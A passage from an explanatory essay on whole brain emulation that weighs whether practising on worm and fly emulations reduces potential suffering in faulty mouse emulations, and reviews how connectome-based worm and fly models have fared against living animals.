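Suppose mouse researchers would do 100 runs at each of ten stages, with 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of the faults fixed. Lessons from worms and flies let them skip the early stages:

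| Faults already fixed when mouse work starts | Runs avoided | Harm avoided if crude emulations feel fully | Harm avoided if feeling grows with repairs | Harm avoided if feeling needs nearly everything right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 49% | 15% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 73% | 42% | 7% |
| 70% | 70% | 89% | 72% | 32% |

The last column shows that researchers who skip half of the faulty mouse runs avoid only 7% of the harm, because the runs they skip are mostly harmless. The carry-over counts only runs, so it can greatly overstate the suffering avoided.

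Still, in this table, practice never adds to the harm done to mice. The mouse researchers would have passed through the dangerous middle stages anyway, and practice only lets them skip the earlier ones. Worm and fly emulations would go through dangerous middle stages of their own, which add to the harm practice does. Practice could make things worse for mice only if it changed how far the mouse project gets or how many runs take place in the middle stages.

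Practice could increase total harm by letting the project get further. Suppose that without practice the project would have run out of money with 30% of the faults fixed, and that an emulation's capacity to feel grows in step with repairs. The first four stages would cause 46 units of harm. If practice lets the researchers start at 30% and continue to 90%, they cause 140 units. The earlier estimate that a 6% rise in harm per run would cancel the benefit of practice also relies on this kind of change. It assumes that without practice the remaining 850 faulty runs would have been cruder and less capable of suffering.

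No experiment can show which column is right, because nobody can measure what an emulation feels. The evidence from living brains is mixed. Many people remain conscious after losing a large part of their brain to a stroke or an operation, which suggests that feeling can survive a lot of damage. But people lose consciousness in dreamless sleep even though their connectome stays almost exactly the same. The neuroscientists Joshua Morgan and Jeff Lichtman, whom Mandelbaum quotes, note that drugs can quickly bring on sleep, excitement or hallucinations, probably without changing the connectome at all. So an emulation might have all the right wiring and feel nothing until researchers correct its chemistry or its settings.

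A damaged human brain is also a poor guide to a crude emulation, because a stroke destroys one region and leaves the rest working, whereas an emulation could have a small error in every synapse. The first possibility seems more plausible for emulations with a few localised faults, and the third for emulations that are slightly wrong everywhere.

Longer runs make the middle stages worse. Researchers have no reason to continue a run that has crashed, but they may leave a nearly working emulation running for simulated months to see whether it learns or ages normally. If harm is proportional to time, a few long runs could cause more harm than thousands of short ones, and the table would understate how much harm remains after practice.

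Researchers might avoid some of the runs in which a faulty emulation could suffer by testing pieces of a brain separately. An emulated retina or stretch of spinal cord is less likely than a whole brain to feel anything, and researchers could fix many of its faults before connecting it to the rest. They would miss faults that appear only when the pieces form loops, such as a feedback gain that rises above 1 when two regions that work correctly on their own excite each other.

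*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar argument about another danger. It argues that a complete human emulation would be very helpful, but that solving between 5% and 95% of the problems would be quite bad, because partial results would speed up the development of dangerous AI. Both arguments depend on where the work is likely to stop. If a mouse project is likely to stall halfway, it is likely to cause much of the harm and produce few of the benefits.

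### If no emulation feels anything

All of this assumes that software can feel. Mandelbaum gives the most detailed reasons to doubt this, by comparing three theories of what makes a mental state conscious.

According to the higher-order thought theory, a mental state is conscious when the mind has a thought about it. According to the global workspace theory, a state is conscious when its content is available to many other processes at once, such as reasoning, speech and movement. Both theories define consciousness by what a state does, so a good enough emulation could be conscious. But if the higher-order thought theory is right, an emulated fly would probably feel nothing, because a real fly probably doesn't have thoughts about its own mental states.

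The third theory, which Mandelbaum calls the biological theory, comes mainly from the philosopher Ned Block. On this view, consciousness depends on the particular hardware of neurons, so even a perfectly accurate emulation would feel nothing.

Block's main evidence comes from an experiment in which people briefly saw three rows of four letters. When a cue afterwards indicated which row to report, they could name three or four letters from it, whichever row it was. Without a cue, they could name only three or four letters from the whole display. Block concludes that people consciously see all twelve letters although they can report only a few. If he is right, the global workspace theory is wrong to equate being conscious with being available for report. But other philosophers and psychologists dispute whether people consciously see all the letters. Even if they do, that shows at most that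 two theories are wrong, not that consciousness requires living neurons.

Mandelbaum claims only that the biological theory is still a serious contender. He offers those who reject it another option, which he calls subneural functionalism. On this view, consciousness still depends on what the brain's parts do, but the relevant parts are smaller than neurons, perhaps individual molecules. Software could then be conscious, but only if it copied the brain in far more detail than a connectome provides.

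He also suggests that an emulation without feelings might have no desires and so might not do anything. That seems too strong for an emulated animal in a simulated body. If the model sends the right signals to the right muscles, the body will run away from danger whether or not anything feels afraid. So fleeing from a simulated cat wouldn't prove that an emulated mouse feels fear, and lifelike behaviour wouldn't refute the biological theory.

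The best-known argument on the other side is the philosopher David Chalmers's "dancing qualia" argument. Chalmers supposes that surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond exactly as the neurons did, and that by the end the person's experience of a red apple has become very different, say green. Some fairly small set of those replacements must then make a noticeable difference. Surgeons could install the chips for that set alongside the original neurons and switch between the two, so that the person's experience of the apple flickered between red and something else. But because the chips do exactly what the neurons did, the person would notice nothing and would keep reporting a steady red apple. Chalmers finds this implausible and concludes that the chips must preserve experience.

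A defender of the biological theory can accept that experience might change without the person noticing, since noticing is something the brain does and the chips copy everything the brain does. Even if Chalmers's argument works, it is little help in understanding faulty runs, because it applies only to a copy that functions exactly like a healthy person or animal. It could persuade someone that a perfect emulation of a mouse feels what the mouse feels. But an emulation with a runaway loop or a missing chemical functions differently, so there is no healthy mouse whose experiences it must share.

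If the biological theory is certainly true, no emulation suffers and there is no moral reason to practise on worms and flies before mice. If there is only a chance that no emulation feels anything, that chance lowers the harm per run for both $h_m$ and $h_s$ in the same proportion in the formula for the net benefit of practice, $c N_m h_m - N_s h_s$. Suppose new evidence cuts the chance that any emulation feels something to a tenth of the previous estimate. The invented figures of 150 units of harm prevented and 100 units caused then fall to 15 and 10, and the net benefit falls from 50 to 5. Practice still prevents more harm than it causes, and the break-even point is still 150,000 fly runs, but a benefit of 5 units may no longer justify delaying a medically useful mouse emulation.

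Doubts about suffering that apply only to flies strengthen the case for practising on them first. If the evidence reduces the expected harm of a fly run to a tenth and leaves the mouse figure unchanged, practice prevents 150 units of expected harm and causes 10.

If subneural functionalism is right, an emulation can't feel anything without the right molecular detail. Coarse fly models would then be harmless to practise on, but coarse mouse models would be harmless too, and preventing faulty runs of them would spare no suffering. The risk of suffering begins when researchers add the chemistry to a mouse emulation. To find faults in that chemistry beforehand, they would have to practise on fly emulations detailed enough that they might feel something too.

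## What worm and fly models have revealed so far

A worm connectome from 1986 still hasn't led to a validated emulation, meaning one whose predictions hold up when researchers test them on living worms. One of the main reasons is that the connectome left out the chemistry of the nervous system. It also had faults, and for decades researchers had very little to test a model against.

### Forty years with a worm connectome

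Zanichelli and colleagues report that the 1986 map is a composite that the biologist John White and his team pieced together from images of five worms: three adult hermaphrodites, a larva and an adult male. It included about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 junctions between nerve and muscle, and 600 gap junctions (pores that let current flow directly from one neuron to another). It had a major gap in the ventral cord, the bundle of neurons along the worm's belly that drives its crawling. According to *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, people who tried to complete the diagram assumed, without justification, that several neurons they had reconstructed were typical of others.

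Researchers have repaired much of this by mapping more worms, though gap junctions are still easy to miss. In 2019 they re-mapped both sexes, corrected earlier errors and estimated the strength of each synapse from the number of microscope slices it spanned. There are now about ten reconstructions from separate animals, and comparing them has shown that 40–50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two hermaphrodites of the same age. Nobody knows how much that matters for an emulation.

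Modellers have also had little data on how worm neurons behave. Only a few seem to fire spikes, and most others probably signal through smooth changes in voltage, so an integrate-and-fire model suits them badly. To measure a neuron's electrical behaviour with a fine electrode, researchers have to cut through the worm's outer layer, hold the animal still and record from one or a few cells at a time. OpenWorm, a community project that began building a complete virtual worm in 2011, had such measurements for only a small subset of ion channels, and its modellers estimated the others from similar channels in other species.

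Recordings of many neurons at once still miss much of the nervous system. One of the largest sets covers about 150 head neurons, half the worm's total, in some 60 freely moving worms, at 1.7 images a second in 16-minute sessions. A model could match all of those neurons and be wrong about the other half. These recordings also don't reveal which neuron drives which, and until 2023 researchers had stimulated neurons only in selected circuits.

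### Stimulating neurons one at a time

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, extended that kind of experiment to most of the worm's head. They engineered worms whose neurons respond to purple light, glow when active, and carry coloured markers that identify them. They held each worm still, shone a neuron-sized spot of light on one neuron for 0.3 or 0.5 seconds, and filmed how the others responded. Every 30 seconds they moved on to another neuron, for up to 40 minutes per worm.

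Combined data from 113 worms covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, or 66% of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of those pairs (6%), stimulating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other. The signal could take any route through the network, so the two neurons did not need a synapse between them. The other 94% of pairs cannot all be counted as unresponsive, because the statistical test was strict and the data for many pairs were too variable to establish either a connection or the lack of one.

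Randi and colleagues built a model from the connectome to find out how much of this the wiring could explain. They estimated the strength of each connection from synapse counts, inferred from gene expression whether it was excitatory or inhibitory, and made standard assumptions about timing. Then they stimulated the same neurons in the model.

Pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger real ones, but the model predicted the size of the responses very badly. Randi and colleagues measured an $R^2$ below 0, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means predictions no better than giving every pair the average response.

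A score like that could come from wrong settings (a calibration failure) or from missing parts (a fidelity error). To help separate the two, they used a fitting procedure to choose the best strength and sign for every connection in the wiring diagram, without adding any connections. If calibration had been the only problem, this should have largely fixed it. Agreement improved but was still poor, which suggests a fidelity error, although the fit relied on simplifying assumptions of its own.

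The obvious candidates were chemicals that neurons release outside synapses, which drift through the surrounding fluid to other cells. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment on 18 mutant worms that lack a protein needed to release many of these chemicals, including neuropeptides. A smaller share of neuron pairs responded in the mutants, and their activity fitted the wiring diagram somewhat better than that of normal worms. In 53 pairs, the second neuron responded in normal worms but reliably did not in mutants.

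The neurons M3L and URYVL are one such pair. They have no synapse between them, but M3L makes two neuropeptides for which URYVL has receptors. Another neuron, RID, has only a few weak outgoing connections. Based on the wiring, three kinds of neuron should not have responded to it, but all three responded strongly in normal worms and weakly or not at all in mutants.

Modellers already knew that the connectome left out neuropeptides, but the speed of neuropeptide signals was a surprise. Some of the signals that disappeared in the mutants had taken less than a second. Neuroscientists usually think of neuropeptides as slow, and Randi and colleagues had expected synapses to carry most of the signals visible within 30 seconds. A modeller therefore can't safely omit neuropeptides, even from a simulation that lasts a few seconds.

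The engineered worms in this experiment crawled at 0.02–0.03 millimetres a second, compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms, so their signals may differ too. Some of the disagreement could come from the comparison model's assumptions about timing rather than from the wiring. But many pairs of neurons with a direct synapse showed no response, and that finding doesn't depend on a model. Responses also varied from trial to trial, sometimes switching between excitation and inhibition. Some synapses may work only when the worm is in a particular state, which an average over 113 immobilised worms would hide.

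### A known fault that nobody had fixed

Randi and colleagues also built a simulation directly from the measured responses, and it predicted which neurons tend to be active together better than any version based on wiring. The simulation is useful, but it doesn't fix the fault in the wiring-based versions. It includes the effects of neuropeptides without representing the neuropeptides themselves, so it can't predict what would happen if, for example, a hungry worm released more of one.

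The data needed to add neuropeptides to worm simulations are accumulating. Zanichelli and colleagues count 461 known pairings of a worm neuropeptide with a receptor, and Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023), in *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, mapped which neurons could signal to which others through neuropeptides. But in September 2025, almost two years after that map appeared, Zanichelli and colleagues reported that no worm simulation included neuropeptides.

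Another team left the worm's biology out of its models and trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The best of these networks predict neural activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. If errors keep shrinking with more data as they have so far, predicting nine times as far ahead would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. These networks can't help identify a missing chemical, because none of their parts corresponds to anything in the worm.

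At least one group has tested a model against the atlas. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* describes a model of the small set of neurons that control whether the worm crawls forwards or backwards. The group stimulated the simulated neurons one at a time and compared the resulting map with the one from living worms. Without any stimulus, the model settles into a constant pattern with the forward neurons more active than the reversal neurons. Locking into one pattern would be a crash mode in a complete emulation, but it may be harmless here, because in a living worm these neurons always receive some input from the worm's surroundings and the rest of its nervous system.

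### Worms with bodies

OpenWorm's virtual worm can crawl, but in the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals travel only from the neurons to the body. If the worm bumps into something, its neurons receive no signal. BAAIWorm, which appeared in 2024, builds on OpenWorm's cell and body models and adds sensory feedback. Its simulated worm zigzags towards a chemical, sensing the change in concentration as it moves.

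BAAIWorm is also unusually detailed. It has 96 muscles and 14 types of ion channel, and it divides each neuron into compartments less than two micrometres long. But it includes only 136 of the worm's 300 neurons, and electrode measurements were available to check just five of those. Settings for the rest were assigned by grouping neurons with similar functions.

The model's synaptic properties were not measured either. An optimisation procedure adjusted them until the correlations between the model's neurons resembled those in recordings. The mean squared error was 0.076, so the correlations, which can range from −1 to 1, were typically off by about 0.28 (the square root of 0.076). Even a perfect match would not show which neurons drive which.

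Deleting all of BAAIWorm's synapses or gap junctions disrupted its neural activity and made it crawl badly, so the model's crawling depends on its wiring. But the experiment can't show that the wiring works as it does in a real worm, because many different settings might produce a zigzag crawl that fails when the synapses are removed.

### A fly brain with one fitted number

Given how poorly wiring predicted the worm's activity, the success of a much cruder fly model is surprising. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled 127,400 neurons of an adult fly's brain and gave all of them identical electrical properties. Each is a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, as in the earlier example, but with a synaptic input $g$ that fades after each incoming spike:

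$$T\frac{dv}{dt} = g - (v - V_{\text{rest}}), \qquad \tau\frac{dg}{dt} = -g$$

When an upstream neuron fires, the input $g$ jumps by the number of synapses between the two cells multiplied by a constant, $W$. It jumps up if the upstream neuron is excitatory and down if that neuron is inhibitory. The input then fades with a time constant $\tau$ of 5 milliseconds, while the voltage responds more slowly, with a time constant $T$ of 20 milliseconds.

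| Where it came from | Part of the model |
|---|---|
| Electron microscopy | Which neurons connect, and through how many synapses |
| Software predictions from the images | Each neuron's transmitter, and so whether it excites or inhibits |
| Earlier experiments and models | Resting voltage (−52 mV), firing threshold (−45 mV), time constants, delays |
| Simplifying assumptions | All neurons spike, are silent without input, and either only excite or only inhibit |
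| Fitting | The strength of a single synapse, $W$ = 0.275 mV |

To choose $W$, Shiu and colleagues made the model's sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second and adjusted $W$ until MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's feeding tube, reached roughly 80% of its maximum firing rate. Under the model's equations, activity at one synapse then raises the next neuron's voltage by at most 0.04 millivolts. A silent neuron's voltage must rise by 7 millivolts before it fires, so it needs input from about 160 excitatory synapses at once.

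The model had only one adjustable number, so the modellers had little room to tune it to the answers they wanted. To check that the result depended on the wiring, they shuffled the connection strengths at random. The sugar-sensing neurons then activated MN9 in only 1 of 100 simulations, compared with all simulations with the real connectome.

### What the fly model got right

Shiu and colleagues could test 164 of the model's predictions against living flies, and 91% were correct. Most of the predictions came from one experiment, in which they used light to activate 106 types of neuron in turn and watched whether the fly extended its feeding tube:

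| | Fly extended its feeding tube | Fly did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no extension | 4 | 91 |

That is 101 correct predictions out of 106, or 95%. But a model that always predicted "no extension" would have scored 92 out of 106, or 87%, since most neurons have nothing to do with feeding. A more informative result is that the fly model identified 10 of the 14 types that do trigger extension. Shiu and colleagues recognise the problem and also report the success rate without this experiment, 84% of the remaining 58 predictions.

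The model did worse as the questions got harder. Earlier experiments had identified ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can trigger feeding. The model correctly predicted that all ten would respond to sugar and that eight could activate MN9 by themselves. Five of the ten are also necessary for a normal response to sugar, but the model identified only three of those by its main criterion.

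Some of the model's correct predictions were discoveries. Researchers had thought a little-understood class of taste neurons, labelled Ir94e, helped to attract flies to weak salt. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding, though not enough to stop a fly from responding to very strong sugar. Experiments confirmed both predictions.

### What the fly model got wrong

Shiu and colleagues traced several of their model's wrong predictions to likely causes. For example, activating a type of neuron called Phantom triggers feeding in living flies, but not in the model. Phantom inhibits another neuron, Scapula, which inhibits a neuron that drives feeding, so Phantom probably triggers feeding by reducing Scapula's inhibition. The model's neurons are silent until something excites them, so Scapula is never active enough to suppress feeding, and inhibiting it has no effect. Fixing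 this would require knowing how active each neuron normally is, which the connectome doesn't show.

The model failed in a different way on a neuron called Usnea. Living flies need Usnea to respond normally to sugar, but it made no difference in the model. Shiu and colleagues suspected that Usnea worked through neuropeptides, which the model leaves out. They disrupted a gene for processing neuropeptides in Usnea alone, and the flies behaved as though the whole neuron had been switched off. As in the worm, investigating a wrong prediction led researchers to chemical signalling that is missing from the wiring diagram.

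The tests could also expose connections with the wrong sign. Glutamate can either excite or inhibit fly neurons, but the model assumes that it always inhibits. When Shiu and colleagues made it excitatory, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model the way they do in real flies, and the rate of false alarms in the 106-neuron experiment rose from 1% to 16%. *Connectomes*, a 2026 review, warns that the signs in connectome-based models depend on predicted transmitters, and that errors in those predictions spread through the simulated activity.

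Errors in synapse strength were much harder to detect. With the sensory input adjusted to compensate, making every synapse 30% weaker reduced the model's accuracy from 91% to 85%, and making every synapse 30% stronger reduced it to 88%. Shiu and colleagues present this as evidence that the model is robust, and it is robust for predicting which neurons matter. But the same result means that their tests can barely distinguish a correctly calibrated model from one whose synapses are all 30% too strong.

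Differences in what the researchers measured and which circuits they studied help to explain why wiring seemed to succeed in the fly and fail in the worm. Shiu and colleagues mostly asked whether a neuron would respond or a behaviour would occur, and they warn that their model's firing rates are probably wrong. Randi and colleagues compared the size of the response across thousands of pairs of neurons. The worm's wiring also had some predictive power on coarser questions. Shiu and colleagues chose feeding and grooming circuits partly because they were already well studied, and they expect their method to do badly where neuropeptides or constant inhibition are important.

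### Eon's embodied fly

Eon Systems built its embodied fly by connecting this brain model to a simulated body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the software converts events in the virtual world into activity in the model's sensory neurons. Virtual dust, for example, activates touch neurons in the antennae. After updating the brain, the software turns the activity of a few output neurons into commands for the body, and the resulting movement changes what the fly senses. Two types of output neuron control steering, another controls forward speed, and MN9 controls eating.

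A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the rest of the body, and many of them activate others. Eon replaces this network with a handful of outputs. Separate programs, which other researchers trained to imitate walking flies, control the legs. Eon compares the arrangement to predicting a car's movements from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake without simulating the engine.

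The comparison also shows that the simulated fly's lifelike walk is weak evidence that its brain model is accurate, because the walking programs would produce a good gait for almost any speed and direction. If the brain model's timing were badly wrong, the fly might wander off course, but its legs would still step in the right order.

Vision has the opposite problem, because correct activity in the brain may never reach the body. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of the fly's visual system that combines the wiring with training on a visual task. Eon feeds this model's output into its brain model, where neurons that detect an approaching object can activate escape neurons. But Eon has not yet given the body an escape response, so the simulated fly would appear to ignore a threat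 that its brain had detected.

Eon lists other limits. The neurons have no branching structure, the 15-millisecond step may be too slow for some behaviours, and the project doesn't prove that wiring alone is enough to recover everything a fly does. Its engineers could have identified most of these limits before running the model. Phantom and Usnea came to light only because Shiu and colleagues tested their predictions on living flies. Eon's account of its embodied fly describes no comparable test.

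### The fly that played Beat Saber

Eon needed separate walking programs partly because its brain map stops at the neck. In September 2026, a map of the male fly's nervous system from the Janelia research campus set off a wave of public demonstrations. That map includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Mineault calls this a potential game changer because modellers can now follow signals from the brain through the nerve cord to the body.

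Most of the demonstrations he could check did not do that. The fly that played Beat Saber, a game of slicing blocks in time to music, was overtrained on one song and couldn't play others, according to its creator. It made little use of what it saw, since a player that has memorised a song doesn't need to see the blocks.

Other hobbyists trained a flexible program to turn the connectome's activity into actions. That can work even if the activity is meaningless, as long as different inputs produce different patterns. The program learns which action goes with each pattern, so all the skill is in the program. Still others adjusted the connectome model itself by backpropagation, a standard way of training artificial neural networks. Mineault comments that in projects like these "the connectome is beside the point".

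There is a simple way to check: shuffle the connections, as Shiu and colleagues did, retrain the program, and see whether the fly plays any worse. If it plays just as well, the demonstration says nothing about fly wiring. Mineault thinks that running a full loop through an intact connectome is still a research problem, though he expects that some of the public experiments may yield real science. (He also rejects the idea, which spread with the videos, that the virtual flies were being tortured.)

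### Many settings, the same recordings

Training can hide a model's faults because different settings can produce the same output, and knowing the connectome only partly solves this.

Consider two neurons, A and B. An input of 1 unit reaches A directly, and it also reaches B, which passes its activity on to A. The connectome shows that all three connections have a strength of 1. It doesn't show each neuron's gain, the number by which the neuron multiplies its total input. B's activity is then $g_B$, and A's is $g_A(1 + g_B)$. Suppose researchers record only A and measure an activity of 3:

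| Gain of A | Gain of B | Activity of A | Activity of B | Activity of A with B silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1.5 |

All three models fit the recording perfectly, but they give different values for B and different predictions of what would happen if someone switched B off. If researchers also record B and measure 2, only the model in the middle row still fits. This works only because they know the connection strengths. If those were unknown too, A might get its 3 units entirely from the direct input or entirely from B, and recording both neurons would not show which.

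Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied the same problem in larger networks. They built artificial networks, called teachers, to stand in for the animal. Each teacher had a student, a second network with the same connections but different gains and other single-neuron settings. They trained the student to match the activity of some of the teacher's neurons, then checked whether it also matched the rest. Two of the teachers used real fly wiring, one from the circuit that controls movement in larvae and the other from the adult's internal compass.

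In an earlier talk at the van Vreeswijk Theoretical Neuroscience Seminar (2024), Beiran reported that the connectome alone is often not enough to determine a network's activity. Student networks with the teacher's wiring could perform the same task using different internal activity. Adding recordings from a small number of neurons was enough to predict the others well above chance, but the predictions failed without the connectome. The number of recorded neurons needed depended on how many independent patterns the network's activity contained, not on the size of the network.

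If the activity of a million neurons rises and falls together in a few patterns, a small sample may be enough when researchers can't record the whole brain. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's theory can also estimate which neurons would be most useful to record.

However, the teacher was a model, and the student had a complete and correct copy of its connections. A living worm also sends signals through neuropeptides, which a student built from its synapses would lack. Training might still make the student match the recorded neurons by distorting its gains, but the student would then be wrong in situations the recordings did not cover.

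Models of other brain circuits can behave alike despite large internal differences. *Degeneracy Explains Diversity in Interneuronal Regulation of Pattern Separation* compares simulated networks of the dentate gyrus, part of a mammal's memory system. Four of them had similar activity in their main cells and did their task about equally well, although their synaptic strengths were very different and one had an entire class of neurons that never fired.

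### Which faults come to light

Small organisms are useful for finding missing parts and wrong signs in an emulation if researchers can manipulate individual neurons. Randi and colleagues recorded from 186 of the 188 neurons in the worm's head. Shiu and colleagues had fly strains that let them activate one type of neuron at a time. With this access, researchers can trace a wrong prediction to a particular cell and examine that cell in the animal to find out what is special about it.

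Carrying these lessons over to mammals also depends on fixing faults, and there is less evidence of that. Better mapping has corrected many errors in the worm's wiring, and BAAIWorm added the feedback that OpenWorm lacked. But Eon built its 2026 fly on the 2024 brain model without adding the missing neuropeptides or background activity.

Other faults go unnoticed because nobody has tested the conditions that would reveal them. For example, the fly model does not represent hunger, so it responds to sugar the same way before and after a meal.

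Crashes may also be going unnoticed. Shiu and colleagues ran their model for one second at a time, and nothing in it was active until they stimulated it. The runs were too short to show a feedback loop that takes ten seconds to run away, and a loop among silent neurons would never have started. When they increased synaptic strength by 30%, the predictions were not ruined, which suggests that the simulated feeding circuit is not close to running away. We can infer little from this about the rest of the brain, or about the same circuit in a fly whose neurons are always active.

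Small errors in calibration are the hardest to detect. For instance, a test that checks only whether an animal flinches would miss a pain circuit that overreacts to a pinch. Researchers would have to compare how strongly and for how long neurons respond, in animals that are free to move and in more than one internal state. The worm atlas, the most thorough comparison of this kind so far, used immobilised worms and showed that the wiring-based model did not come close to matching their neural responses.

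## Which fixes carry over to mammals

A fix made in a fly model helps with a mouse model only if the mouse model has the same fault and the same repair works there. Software for tracing neurons should carry over almost completely, but the settings that keep a whole fly circuit stable will probably carry over very little. The carry-over ($c$ in the net benefit formula) therefore depends on which faults would cause most of the faulty mouse runs. In mammalian models so far, the best-documented problems have come from parameter values, circuit settings and missing long-range inputs, and fixing these is hard to practise on a fly.

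### From tracing software to circuit settings

Tools carry over best because they depend little on the animal. A program that follows neurons from slice to slice has to recognise cell membranes, which look much alike in flies and mice. If it tends to lose thin branches, it will miss connections in both animals, and a better program will recover them in both. A simulator that delivers spikes a millisecond late will do so with any connectome. Test methods carry over too. Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connections in their fly model to see whether a result depended on the wiring, and the same test works on any connectome.

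Tools debugged on worms and flies still have new problems in mammals. Mouse neurons are larger and harder to trace. Zanichelli and colleagues report that by January 2025, people had proofread only about 1,700 axons in a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex that contains about 120,000 neurons. They also estimate that a model of a whole mouse brain needs 1–2 terabytes of memory, which is more than the 288 gigabytes on a leading chip, so it must be split across several chips. A fly model fits on one chip, and practising on flies therefore won't reveal errors in how chips exchange spikes.

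Rules for inferring a neuron's function from its structure and molecules should carry over in part, because the physics of cell membranes is the same in every animal and many of the molecules are similar. For example, researchers first identified the genes for several potassium channels in fruit flies, then found close relatives in mammals. A rule that uses the potassium channels in a neuron's membrane to predict how quickly it recovers after a spike might therefore work in both flies and mammals.

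Parameter values carry over less well because each depends on the model's other assumptions. Shiu and colleagues chose a synaptic strength of 0.275 millivolts for fly neurons that fire after a rise of 7 millivolts. The typical neuron in the earlier integrate-and-fire example needs a rise of 15 millivolts, so the same synapse would have about half the effect relative to the threshold. Mice also lack the feeding neuron that they used to choose the value, so modellers would have to choose it again from mouse data.

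Settings for a whole circuit, such as the balance between excitation and inhibition, probably carry over worst. They compensate for one another within a particular wiring diagram, and a small change in the wiring can call for different settings. Pisokas, Heinze and Webb give an example in an abstract for the *29th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2020). Fruit flies and locusts both track which way they are facing with a ring of neurons that has the same eightfold layout. Two apparently minor anatomical differences make the fly's circuit respond faster to sudden turns and the locust's more tolerant of variation in its membranes and synapses. A modeller who had practised on locusts would underestimate how accurate the settings of a fly model need to be.

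The fixes that carry over best to mammals also require the fewest trial emulations of worms and flies. Researchers can improve tracing software on dead tissue from any animal, including mice, and can test a simulator on artificial networks that nobody thinks can feel. They do have to run emulated flies to find the settings that stabilise them, but those settings are of little use in a mouse. The case for emulating worms and flies first therefore depends heavily on the rules for inferring function from structure.

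### Learning the rules where everything can be measured

Learning these rules in small animals is the central hope of Zanichelli and colleagues' strategy. It would work roughly as follows:

1. Researchers collect activity, wiring and molecular data from the same worms, flies or larval zebrafish.
2. They fit a model that predicts what each neuron does from its shape, connections and molecules.
3. They test the model's predictions on neurons and animals that they left out of the fitting.
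4. They apply the model to a mouse connectome and check the results against whatever mouse recordings they have.

The last step is necessary because nobody can record a whole mouse brain in the same way. Microscopes can film about a million neurons at once across the surface of the mouse cortex, at two images a second. But brain tissue scatters light, so individual cells are visible only to a depth of about 1–1.5 millimetres, and most of the brain's 70 million neurons are deeper than that. Zanichelli and colleagues call the mouse "the critical test case" for inferring function from structure. In a May 2026 article, the Allen Institute, a Seattle research organisation, expects the same problem in humans, where researchers might still have to infer the function of some neurons even with a huge increase in computing power.

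Success at the third step doesn't guarantee success at the fourth. The neurons left out of the fitting are still fly neurons, so a rule could predict them very well because of something that is true only of flies. Researchers could check for this by testing a rule learned in worms and flies on zebrafish before trusting it in mice. A rule that failed in zebrafish would be unlikely to work in mammals.

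Researchers could also learn the rules from a piece of mouse brain. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons while a mouse watched videos, then mapped a cubic millimetre of brain that contained them. A rule learned from these data would already apply to a mammal, and learning it would not require running an emulated fly.

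But the cubic millimetre of mouse brain comes from the visual cortex. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the whole neocortex holds only about 8.6 million of a mouse's neurons, while the cerebellum has about 52 million. A rule learned in the visual cortex would still have to work in very different tissue. Many inputs to the cubic millimetre also come from neurons outside it, whereas a fly connectome includes nearly all the neurons that influence one another. Researchers can therefore learn more about how a complete network behaves from flies, and more about what a mouse synapse does from pieces of mouse brain.

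### What is different about a mouse

Whether a synapse excites or inhibits is the simplest thing to infer about it, but even a rule for this can work in flies and fail badly in mammals. Shiu and colleagues improved their fly model by assuming that glutamate always inhibits. In the mouse cortex, glutamate is the main excitatory transmitter, so applying the same rule would turn almost every excitatory neuron there into an inhibitory one, and the emulated neurons would probably stop firing.

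Glutamate usually excites neurons in mammals but inhibits many neurons in flies, because those fly neurons have a glutamate receptor that lets in chloride, and mammals lack this receptor. The rule that a synapse usually inhibits if its receptor lets in chloride would hold for both animals. So rules that describe mechanisms are the most likely to carry over, but learning them requires molecular data that most connectomes lack.

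Dendrites, the branches on which neurons receive most of their inputs, show the same thing with numbers. Shiu and colleagues' model treats each neuron as a single point, so a synapse has the same effect wherever it is. In a real dendrite, voltage leaks away as it travels. For a steady signal in a long, uniform dendrite, the share that remains after a distance $x$ is

$$e^{-x/\lambda}, \qquad \text{where } \lambda = \sqrt{\frac{d}{4}\cdot\frac{R_m}{R_i}}$$

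Here $d$ is the dendrite's diameter, $R_m$ is the resistance of its membrane and $R_i$ is the resistance of the fluid inside it. With ordinary values for the resistances (20,000 Ω cm² and 150 Ω cm), a fine dendrite 0.2 micrometres thick has a $\lambda$ of about 260 micrometres. A synapse on it 50 micrometres from where the neuron starts its spikes delivers 82% of its signal. A dendrite 1 micrometre thick has a $\lambda$ of about 580 micrometres. In the large neurons of the mouse cortex, a synapse on such a dendrite can be 700 micrometres away, and it delivers about 30%.

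If researchers learn how much voltage each of the closer synapses contributes and apply that figure to the distant ones, they will make the distant synapses almost three times too strong. If they instead learn the equation for how voltage falls along a dendrite, they can measure the length and thickness of each mouse dendrite in the connectome and calculate the loss. The equation is still incomplete, because the dendrites of many large cortical neurons also produce local spikes, which can boost a distant signal. To predict these spikes, a modeller needs to know which channels are in the dendrite.

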